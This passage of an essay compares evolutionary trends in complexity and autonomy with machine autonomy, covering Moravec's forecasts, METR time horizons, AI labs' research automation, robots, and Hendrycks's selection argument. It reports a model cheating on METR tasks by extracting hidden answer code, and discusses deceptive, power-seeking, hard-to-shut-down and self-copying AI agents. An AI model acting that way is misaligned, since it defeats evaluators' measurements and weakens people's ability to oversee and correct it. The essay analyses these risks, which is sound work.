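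Changing one rule, so that each lineage above the floor moves up 60 per cent of the time, produces a driven trend. The mean is then about 22 after 100 steps and about 2,000 after 10,000. The bottom of the range also empties, and after 10,000 steps the lowest of the thousand lineages will be near 1,700.

Driven and passive trends support different forecasts. With driven steps, we can reasonably expect any given lineage to be higher later. With passive steps, the mean will continue to rise, to about 113 after another 10,000 steps, but a lineage at 300 is as likely to go down next as up. McShea applied this distinction to primate intelligence in 1994. If forces acting on most primate lineages raised their intelligence, we can reasonably expect further increases. If the rise was passive, a species at the upper end, such as ours, is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

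Gould's main evidence was bacteria. In a passage reproduced in prof-pangaea's *Progress vs. Variation Part II*, he points out that the earliest fossils are all bacteria, loosely defined, and that nothing else existed for more than half of life's history. Bacteria are close to the minimum complexity a living thing can have, which he called the "left wall". In his view, the most common kind of organism has stayed near that minimum ever since, while the range of complexity has extended upward.

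The critical essay *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* describes Gould as claiming that evolution is essentially random overall and that natural selection does not produce complexity. But a passive trend is compatible with natural selection at every step. Selection might make one lineage of beetles larger because its predators are small, and another smaller because its food is scarce. Each change has a cause, but the two have no common direction. Selection can even set the lower limit on complexity, by eliminating any organism that becomes too simple to survive.

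### How biologists tell the difference

In 1994, McShea described three tests for telling driven trends from passive ones. The simplest is to check whether the lowest value in a group rises along with the mean. If it does, the trend is probably driven, because random spreading would have left some lineages near the old minimum. An unchanged minimum suggests a passive trend but doesn't prove it, since a bias can act on most of a group while a few small or simple members stay as they were.

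The second test compares ancestors with their descendants. If increases and decreases are about equally common, the trend is passive, and if increases clearly outnumber decreases, it is driven. The ancestors must be well above the floor. As *Evolutionary Trends* explains, a very simple ancestor will probably have more complex descendants under either kind of trend, so it can't help distinguish them. This test is the most powerful, but true ancestors can seldom be identified in the fossil record. Biologists usually use older and younger species of the same genus instead, or ancestral values reconstructed from an evolutionary tree.

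The third test, the subclade test, uses species from a single period. Passive and driven trends can both give a whole group a long tail of high values, so a biologist examines one branch of the group, a subclade, that lies well away from the floor. If the branch's values are spread symmetrically, the floor probably produced the tail in the larger group, and the trend is passive. If the branch has its own long upper tail, a bias towards increase probably affects the branch too, and the trend is driven.

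Whether a trend is driven or passive can depend on the scale. *Evolutionary Trends* describes a case in which every branch has a driven trend, some up and some down, while the group as a whole has only a passive one. A driven trend also doesn't have to benefit the organisms. If an arthropod's legs all start out alike, almost any change to them makes them less alike, so complexity tends to rise even if natural selection neither favors nor opposes it. *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that McShea's category of driven trends leaves out one kind of directional trend. Lineages with high values of a trait may split more often or die out less often, which raises the group's average even though the trait doesn't tend to increase within any lineage.

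Body size is the trait biologists have studied most, because of Cope's rule, the claim that lineages tend to grow larger over time. The results are mixed. David Jablonski found in 1997 that the rule did not hold for Cretaceous molluscs. In North American fossil mammals, John Alroy found in 1998 that newer species did tend to be larger than older ones of the same genus. Horses, once the textbook case, stayed between roughly 10 and 50 kilograms for the first 35 million of their 55 million years. They then diversified, and some branches became larger while others stayed the same size or shrank. Among North American members of the dog family, lineages that grew larger became more likely to go extinct, and such extinctions can end a trend.

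The evidence for a trend in complexity depends on which kind of complexity is measured. In *A Virtue Made of Necessity*, Toman and Flegr (2018) regard the rise in hierarchical complexity, the nesting of cells within bodies and bodies within colonies, as well supported for life as a whole. They conclude that the maximum complexity of body form has grown for long periods in some lineages and declined in others, and that it is unclear whether the trend is driven or passive.

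Studies of single groups have found more definite patterns. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* applied the ancestor–descendant and subclade tests to mammalian backbones and reported directional, sustained changes. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* used McShea's tests on a group of photosynthetic bacteria and found a driven trend. This complicates Gould's view that bacteria have changed little, although the study measured the complexity of DNA sequences rather than of bodies.

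*Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* modelled the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives, and rejected both a random walk and a steady long-term push. In the best models, complexity stayed near one of several levels before shifting to another. A series of such steps can look like a steady trend over a long enough period, but a forecaster can't use that trend to predict when the next step will come, or whether there will be one.

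Nobody appears to have run McShea's tests on autonomy. The ancestor–descendant and subclade tests need a value for each species, and autonomy has no agreed scale. The minimum test is easier to apply, at least roughly, because bacteria are still near the lowest level of autonomy. This suggests a passive trend for life as a whole, but leaves open whether something favoured increases within a group such as vertebrates. A biologist could start with a single feature, such as how much body temperature changes with air temperature, and count gains and losses across a family tree.

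### Moravec's timetable

*Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999) is the best-known attempt to derive a timeline for machines from the evolution of animals. Moravec, then a principal research scientist at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, admitted that robotics had failed to live up to the predictions of the 1950s, and he blamed weak computers. He thought the robots' bodies were adequate, but the processors that controlled them were only as powerful as an insect's nervous system.

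To compare computers with brains, Moravec started from the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye. A thin layer of circuitry there detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that an efficient program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection. A computer doing the retina's job therefore needs to run 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The human brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of retinal circuitry, so Moravec multiplied 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 to get 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.

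He then described four generations of general-purpose robots. Lizardlike robots would do simple chores using fixed programs, and mouselike robots would also learn from success and failure. Monkeylike robots would rehearse actions in a simulation of the world before trying them, and humanlike robots would reason abstractly as well. Moravec (2003) kept the sequence in *robotics*, an *Encyclopædia Britannica* article, but put the first generation ten years later.

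| Animal level | Computing power (MIPS) | Date given in 1999 | Date given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | around 2020 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | none | within a decade of the lizard |
| Monkey | 5 million | none | 2040 |
| Human | 100 million | 2040 | before 2050 |

Moravec supported these dates with two calculations in his 2003 article. First, a human brain is 100,000 times as large as a guppy's, and he expected computers to become 100,000 times as powerful in 30 years. Second, he compared the pace of robotics with that of evolution. Animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and brains like a guppy's perhaps 200 million years later. He judged that robots had made similar progress in about 20 years, so they might match the remaining 350 million years of evolution in about 35 years.

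### The timetable in 2026

If anything, Moravec underestimated the growth of computing power. Single processors built for AI passed 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second before 2020, some twenty years ahead of his date for human-level machines. The comparison is rough because these chips reach such speeds by doing many low-precision calculations in parallel, whereas Moravec was counting ordinary instructions. But a shortage of computing power is unlikely to be what now keeps robots below the level of a lizard.

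AI's cognitive abilities have also advanced quickly, but not in the order Moravec predicted. By 2026, AI systems could write software, hold long conversations and solve advanced mathematical problems, abilities he had expected only in his fourth generation of robots. They acquired these abilities without first gaining the practical competence of a lizard or a mouse. Moravec had expected abstract reasoning to come from successors to theorem provers and expert systems, which work from rules that people write down. In 2003 he described neural networks, which learn from examples, as useful in certain limited areas, but they became the basis of today's systems. His record is a fair illustration of Popper's argument about knowledge, since he was roughly right about a quantity that was already growing steadily and wrong about which method would succeed.

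Robots' physical skills have developed much more slowly than he forecast. He accurately described the first mass-market robot as a low vacuum cleaner that learns its way around a home and returns to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. However, he also forecast a person-sized robot that its owner could program for almost any simple chore, first by 2010 and then by about 2020. Companies have built many humanoid robots since, but in 2026 a machine that can tidy, dust and take out the rubbish in an unfamiliar house is at best an early product, still far from an ordinary appliance. His date for humanlike robots is more than a decade away, so that part of the forecast can't be judged yet.

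Moravec said in 1999 that he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some animal or human skill after their computers had enough power to match the whole brain, because brains would then have some fundamental ability that computers lack. On his own figures, housework now seems to be such a skill. That doesn't establish that brains have such an ability, because his estimate of the brain's computing power, which he based on the retina, may be too low, and robots may lack suitable training data, hands or sensors. The delay does count against his assumption that ability follows fairly promptly once the computing power is available.

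### From geological time to decades

The evolutionary calculation has problems that would remain even if every date had come true. It takes its speed from one comparison, 200 million years of evolution against 20 years of robotics. Moravec also mentions the electronic tortoises that W. Grey Walter had built by 1950, which he likens to simple bacteria. Counting from 1950, robots took 53 years to reach the level of a guppy instead of 20. At that pace the remaining 350 million years of evolution would take robots about 93 years, and humanlike robots would arrive around 2096 instead of 2038. The later date is probably too pessimistic, since the 53 years include progress that evolution made before there were any nervous systems. Still, a reasonable change to the starting point moves the forecast by 58 years.

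The stages were also unevenly spaced. Reptiles appeared more than 300 million years ago, mammals a little over 200 million years ago, and monkeys roughly 40 million years ago. At ten million times the speed of evolution, going from lizard to mouse should take about ten years, from mouse to monkey about seventeen, and from monkey to human about four. Moravec's revised dates allow roughly ten years for each step. They follow the expected growth of computing power much more closely than they follow the fossil record.

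The sequence of fish, lizard, mouse, monkey and human also exists only in hindsight, because it follows the branch that leads to us at every fork and ignores the rest. Most descendants of early fish are still fish, and today's lizards have been evolving for exactly as long as we have. Gould made the same point about horses. If the dwarfed *Nannippus* had survived and the familiar large horse had died out, textbooks would not have described a steady increase in size. A defender of Moravec could reasonably answer that evolution's lack of an aim doesn't matter because engineers know where they want to go, but that answer bases the forecast on the engineers' aim rather than on the history of vertebrates.

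Biology also doesn't determine how many years of evolution correspond to a year of robotics. Moravec's factor of ten million comes entirely from how fast robots had improved up to then, so using it to forecast assumes that they will keep improving at that rate. Evolution doesn't help predict how long interruptions in robotics will last either. Horses went 35 million years without a significant change in size, which would be a pause of three and a half years at Moravec's rate. But a pause in robotics would last as long as the technical or commercial obstacle that caused it, and industrial robotics did decline through most of the 1990s.

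Finally, different tasks are easy for computers and for brains. Moravec explains that evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years for recognising things and finding the way, while arithmetic was irrelevant to survival, so people do sums slowly and computers do them millions of times faster. If difficulty depends so much on how a machine works, there is little reason to expect machines to acquire abilities in the order that animals did. His explanation also suggests that movement and perception, the oldest and most refined abilities, would be among the hardest to engineer, which fits the uneven record of 2026 better than his timetable does.

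### What a better forecast needs

The best defence of extrapolating from evolution is that it needs no law of history. A forecaster only has to name a cause that raised autonomy in the past and show that the same cause acts on machines. Popper allowed such reasoning. In the 1957 preface, which naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he accepts that people can test social theories, such as those in economics, by predicting that certain developments will occur under certain conditions.

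Moravec named a commercial cause for progress in robots. He expected useful robots to sell, sales to pay for better engineering, and better robots to sell more widely, so that ability would rise as cost fell. He also knew that practical problems could stop this cycle. Companies in the 1980s and 1990s built mobile robots that worked, and many industrial customers were eager to have them. Most lost interest when they found that installing a robot or changing its route required an expensive specialist. Customers also rejected robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Moravec inferred that a robot had to work for at least six months before anything went wrong.

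If buyers continue to prefer machines that need less attention, and engineers can supply them at an acceptable price, operational autonomy will rise. Popper allowed conditional forecasts of this kind. The rise would stop if supervision became very cheap, if failures became very costly, or if the law required a person to be present. Economic evidence is needed to establish whether the market rewards autonomy, since the fossil record cannot show this.

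The defence depends on evolution only if the same cause operates in both animals and robots. One possible shared cause is that surroundings change, and anything that can cope with more of the changes by itself can work in more places. This is true of a mammal on a cold night and of a delivery robot in a blocked corridor. But even a shared advantage would lead to more autonomy only where the benefit outweighed the extra food an animal needs or the extra cost to a robot's buyer. It would also not support the stronger predictions, because a customer who wants a floor cleaned for six months without a breakdown has no reason to want a cleaner that chooses its own work or copies itself.

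## How autonomous are today's machines?

The customers Moravec described wanted a robot that would work for six months before anything went wrong. AI systems that write software rarely work that long at a stretch, and researchers usually measure them by the difficulty of the tasks they can finish. The best-known such measure is the time horizon, published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. This is only indirect evidence of operational autonomy, and it covers only work done on a computer, so assessing robots requires separate evidence.

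### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check. It pays experienced professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task. An agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools over many steps. The agent succeeds less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to its success rate. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of success.

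The curve is logistic. The chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success declines. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave that model a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points put k at about 0.58, which means each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the model would succeed 95 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about two minutes. This is an extrapolation, and METR says that measuring very high reliability would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But it shows how much a machine's autonomy depends on the reliability its owner wants before leaving it alone.

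A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who knows which tasks an agent reliably completes can leave those to it, regardless of its average success rate.

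### From four minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the series as of April 2026. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could complete tasks that took a human programmer about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

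The warning follows from METR's method, which needs long tasks that the model fails as well as shorter ones that it solves to locate the point where success falls to 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 already solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and as Lee points out, METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 hours to 66. In response to the excitement over Mythos Preview, Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks had run out only at the 50 per cent level, and that they left plenty of room to measure success at 80 or 95 per cent. He is right that 50 per cent is a low bar for unsupervised work, but the 80 per cent horizons have grown at a similar rate, so a stricter standard shortens the horizons much more than it changes their growth rate.

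The trend's speed depends on which years one includes. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because companies could not keep rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

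In November 2026 METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is again about a tenfold increase per year, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared. The models did worse where success was a matter of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical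 arguments.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time could still be biased, because METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

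Cheating also makes autonomy difficult to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR found and scored such attempts.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects to the tasks themselves. None involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. METR acknowledges these differences from ordinary work. They matter especially for autonomy, because a machine working unattended outside a test will meet people and other machines, and some of its mistakes will be irreversible.

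### Inside the AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI systems do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. That is a big increase in six months, even if the ratings are generous. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and "lead" includes work that Claude does under human supervision. A model can lead a project in this sense without having chosen it or having the authority to continue it.

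Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In their report of 5 November, they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI use accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). However, staff told METR that the research still advanced mainly with AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions played a smaller part, so faster research doesn't by itself show that the models are working alone. The public can't check the estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive, and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose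 cooperation it relies on.

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide whether to pursue a result. Help Net Security (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, noted that people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

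The company's next report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

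Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) relays OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand to agents. If they learn to delegate only what agents do well, the success rate rises even if the agents don't improve. The same article reports that in October each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. This may be a better measure of operational autonomy than any success rate, because nobody can closely watch that much work, so the average agent must be getting less attention per hour than it did in the spring.

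In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the time-horizon figures. Using internal data from Google and OpenAI, he calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist who knows it may be as much as ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, probably because real work is messier than a test. Both kinds of data show agents handling longer tasks than before, but the internal data are a much better guide to when a person can safely stop watching.

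### Driverless cars, warehouse robots and humanoids

Robots have no equivalent of METR's series, and companies seldom publish how often people intervene. Driverless taxis provide the best evidence. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. An assistant gives guidance when a car's software requests it, for example on how to get round a blocked lane, but the software keeps driving. If each assistant helps one car at a time, at most 2.3 per cent of the fleet can receive help at once. The limit is higher as a share of the cars on the road, since some are always charging or parked. Actual use is probably well below the limit, because a company needs spare staff for busy periods. The head of Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi business, said in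 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

A machine that rarely needs human help on average can still depend on it seriously. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a small group of people first. So many cars did this at once that the replies fell behind and cars stood still in the streets. Human drivers had trouble too, but each could decide without waiting for that group.

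The cars depend on people even more for physical upkeep. Workers at depots clean, plug in and repair them. A passenger who leaves a door open can strand a car, and in early 2026 Waymo was paying delivery drivers in Atlanta to close the doors.

Warehouse robots work in simpler surroundings. Amazon, which had deployed over a million robots by mid-2025, keeps many of them on floors closed to ordinary staff, where they carry shelves and drive themselves to chargers. Technicians go in to pick up fallen goods and free stuck robots. When Amazon opened its most automated warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, it said the building needed 30 per cent more people in maintenance and engineering jobs. The robots need little moment-to-moment attention partly because Amazon designed the building to remove most of what could disrupt their work. A robot vacuum has to handle more disruptions in a crowded living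 room.

Humanoid robots have the shortest record. Figure, an American company, reported in late 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina and loaded over 90,000 metal parts. This was real factory work, but it was limited to one job at one kind of workstation. The company set a target of zero human interventions per shift and reported that the forearm failed most often. In 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for a home humanoid whose owner can book a remote human operator for chores the robot can't yet do, so a person may have controlled the robot during a given chore. The Chinese company UBTech has shown a factory humanoid that swaps its own battery in about three minutes. This removes one common reason for a person to step in, although people still supply the batteries and the electricity.

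### Rosslenbroich's features applied to machines

All of this concerns operational autonomy. The trend in the history of life, as far as Rosslenbroich establishes one, concerns organismal autonomy, and his five features allow a direct comparison. That comparison first requires deciding what counts as the machine. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its time, is a file of numbers that does nothing until computers run it, so the fairest comparison with an organism includes the data centre, with its servers, cooling and power supply. A mobile robot has a clearer boundary because it has a body.

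Data centres and robots are both well separated from their environment. Walls, filters and access controls protect the data centre, and a good outdoor robot has a casing that keeps out dust and rain. But neither makes or renews its own boundary as a bacterium does, so a cracked casing stays cracked until somebody replaces it.

Data centres and robots also maintain homeostasis. In a data centre, cooling systems keep the chips within a safe temperature range, batteries and generators take over when the grid fails, and software moves work away from a broken server. A robot monitors its battery and may slow its motors to stop them overheating. These controls resemble an animal's more closely than a room thermostat does, because they protect the machine itself. In the data centre, though, the model usually plays no part in them, and the cooling would work the same way if the servers were processing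 payrolls.

Mobile robots have gained most from internalization. Early experimental robots often relied on a large computer elsewhere, while a driverless car carries its sensors, maps and enough computing power to keep driving if the connection drops. An AI model absorbs a great deal of information during training and can use it without looking anything up. But an agent's tools and its notes from earlier sessions are usually stored outside the model, and the people who run the service can remove them.

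Size affects machines differently from animals. A large animal's bulk helps it stay warm, but a data centre has to get rid of heat, and packing more chips together makes this harder. One cabinet of recent AI servers can draw about 120 kilowatts, more than the heat output of a thousand resting people, and would soon overheat without pumps and chillers. A bigger robot has room for a bigger battery but also needs more energy to move. The battery in Figure's latest humanoid stores about 2.3 kilowatt-hours, enough for roughly five hours. Ten kilograms of human body fat store about 90 kilowatt-hours, enough to sustain a resting person for more than a month.

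Machines come closest to animals in flexibility, and AI models surpass every animal except humans in the range of problems they can work on. Robots are much less flexible, although they no longer need a fixed track or a marked floor. However, even frontier models are far worse than a mouse at maintaining themselves.

| Need | Mouse | Frontier model in a data centre | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|---|
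| Energy | finds and digests food | people run the grid and the generators | may dock or swap a battery itself, but people supply the electricity |
| New parts | builds them from food | people run the chip and server factories | people run the parts factories |
| Repair | heals wounds and replaces cells | software avoids a failed server, and technicians replace it | technicians do nearly all of it |
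| Replacement | breeds | a company trains and installs a successor | a company orders another |

A city dweller's body turns food into new skin, blood and muscle, but a robot can't use a pile of steel, copper and plastic to mend its own forearm. This is a clearer difference in autonomy than dependence on others, since city dwellers also rely on power stations that other people run.

### Do machines have organismal autonomy at all?

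Some biologists and philosophers would reject this comparison because it treats organisms and machines as points on one scale. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for what they thought distinguishes living things. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the system's components, which keep the network going and form the boundary that makes it distinct. A cell's enzymes, for example, help to make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together so they can keep reacting. Maturana and Varela contrasted this with a car, whose parts come from processes unrelated to how it runs. On their definition, a robot that regulates twenty variables is no nearer to being alive than one that regulates two, if other systems make all the parts of both.

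Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio developed a related idea, the closure of constraints, in a 2015 book on biological autonomy. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up while the process lasts. Blood vessels, for example, direct the flow of blood and stay intact from one minute to the next. Over months, however, they need repair, which requires oxygen from the lungs, and the lungs need blood from the vessels. A set of constraints has closure when each one depends on at least one other for its upkeep and helps to maintain at least one other. An organism with closure still takes in food and energy from outside.

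We can apply this idea to a machine by asking what maintains each of its constraints. A gearbox in a robot's arm is a constraint because it channels the force of a motor. Maintaining it takes a technician, a spare part and a factory, none of which the robot's movements sustain. A driverless taxi's fares pay for its repairs, which does form a loop, but that loop runs through a company's accounts and its managers' decisions. The company, with its staff and its cars, maintains itself, and the taxi is one of the things it maintains.

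The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger applies this tradition to AI in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024). He argues that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and will not become so on the present approach. An organism has to keep working to stay alive, so some outcomes are good or bad for it, and its goals ultimately arise from this, whereas somebody else gives an algorithm its target. Jaeger adds that an organism's body and its information processing can't be separated, while engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware. He also says that organisms live in a "large world" of mostly ill-defined problems, while algorithms operate in a "small world" where somebody has already defined the problem. He concludes that true general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from present methods.

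The 2026 results partly fit the last of these points. METR's tasks are a small world in this sense, and the models did worst when METR's staff had to judge an open-ended result. But the tasks that OpenAI's researchers hand to agents were not designed as tests, and success on the two-to-four-hour ones doubled in seven months. Ill-defined work seems to slow these systems down, but these results don't show that they can't do it.

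Functionalists, who hold that a goal or a belief is whatever plays the right part in a system's behaviour, reject the claim that agency requires self-production. They would say that a system has a goal if it represents an outcome, tries different routes to it and corrects its course when one is blocked, wherever the goal came from. People also get many of their aims from evolution and upbringing, and a hunger striker's aim may even conflict with their own survival. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, nobody at METR had asked it to and the tasks forbade it, but the model took a series of effective steps towards a better score. Jaeger could answer that training had supplied the target and the model had only found an unwelcome way to reach it. Both descriptions are accurate, but for someone who has to supervise the system, it matters more that the model pursued the goal effectively than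 whether the goal was its own.

The functionalist reply is much weaker for organismal autonomy. Self-maintenance is also a function, and today's machines don't perform most of it, so a consistent functionalist should agree that they have little or no organismal autonomy. The reply does allow for a future machine that makes its own parts. Maturana and Varela also saw no reason in principle why people could not build an autopoietic system.

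These objections weaken the argument from evolution to different degrees. If "autonomy" means organismal autonomy, autopoiesis and closure rule out premise 3, that machines belong to the same series as living things, for today's machines. Better agents or longer time horizons wouldn't change this, because neither makes a machine more able to produce its own parts. If Jaeger's argument succeeds, it also rules out full goal autonomy for any system built the way today's are. None of the objections affects the weak conclusion that machines will need less supervision, since a driverless taxi can operate without a driver whether or not it is an agent.

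They also don't show that machines can't evolve or acquire reproductive autonomy. A virus particle outside a cell has no metabolism and repairs nothing, yet influenza viruses evolve so quickly that vaccine makers review the strains in their vaccines twice a year. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection don't require the thing that evolves to maintain itself, but something else then has to maintain it. A virus relies on its host's cells, and a model that copied itself without permission would rely on working computers, which for now people have to power, repair and replace.

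## How does selection on machines differ from selection on organisms?

Viruses evolve without maintaining themselves, so we can't tell whether natural selection will shape machines just because today's machines have little organismal autonomy. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that it will, with bad results for people. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

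### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An animal's information is its genes. An AI system's information could be its code, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or habits that other systems imitate. Male lions often kill other males' cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. Hendrycks cites an estimate that a quarter of cub deaths happen this way. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would not last long.

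Hendrycks first argues that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. They will vary, because companies, armies and private users will adapt their agents to different goals. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers can copy a model, modify it or let another model imitate it. His lecture slides of the same title list these three routes. Even a model that a company trains from scratch usually inherits architectures and datasets that worked before. The systems will also differ in fitness, by which he means how widely they spread. Web browsers have gone through a similar process. Internet Explorer once dominated, but people stopped using it after it became slow and incompatible with many websites. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022 and moved to a browser that uses the same underlying technology as its rival, Chrome.

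Hendrycks then argues that deceptive or power-seeking agents can become common even if nobody wants them. Useful agents will spread, but so will agents that only appear useful. An agent that handles much of a firm's daily business is harder to switch off than one the firm relies on less, so it is more likely to be running a year later. Hendrycks also compares an agent told never to break the law with one told only to avoid getting caught. The second has every option the first has, and can also profit from crimes.

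Animals do cooperate, however, so Hendrycks considers whether the usual causes of cooperation would protect people. Reciprocity works when each side can return the other's help, directly or through reputation, but people would have little to offer agents far more capable than themselves. Kin selection favours helping relatives. Under W. D. Hamilton's 1964 rule, a gene for helping spreads if r × b > c, where r is the relatedness of helper and recipient, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. Hendrycks states the inequality wrongly, but this doesn't affect his conclusion. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, so a gene for helping them spreads only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. People and AI systems have an r of about zero, so no benefit is large enough. Identical copies of one model have an r of 1 and might help one another readily.

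Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate, but once people contribute nothing to a group, groups made up only of AI systems will do better. Very intelligent agents might also reason their way to morality, but that would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and the agents act on them. Hendrycks has more hope for incentives during training, something like a conscience inside the system, and institutions that restrain selfish agents. He thinks the strength of selection depends on how fast AI systems change, how much they vary and how hard they compete.

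Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly, which makes his conclusion easier to establish but less informative. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. Hendrycks also includes systems that automate a task and leave people without jobs, a standard the power loom would meet. Selection may well favour systems that replace workers, but that doesn't mean those systems will deceive their owners or resist shutdown.

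### Darwinian spaces

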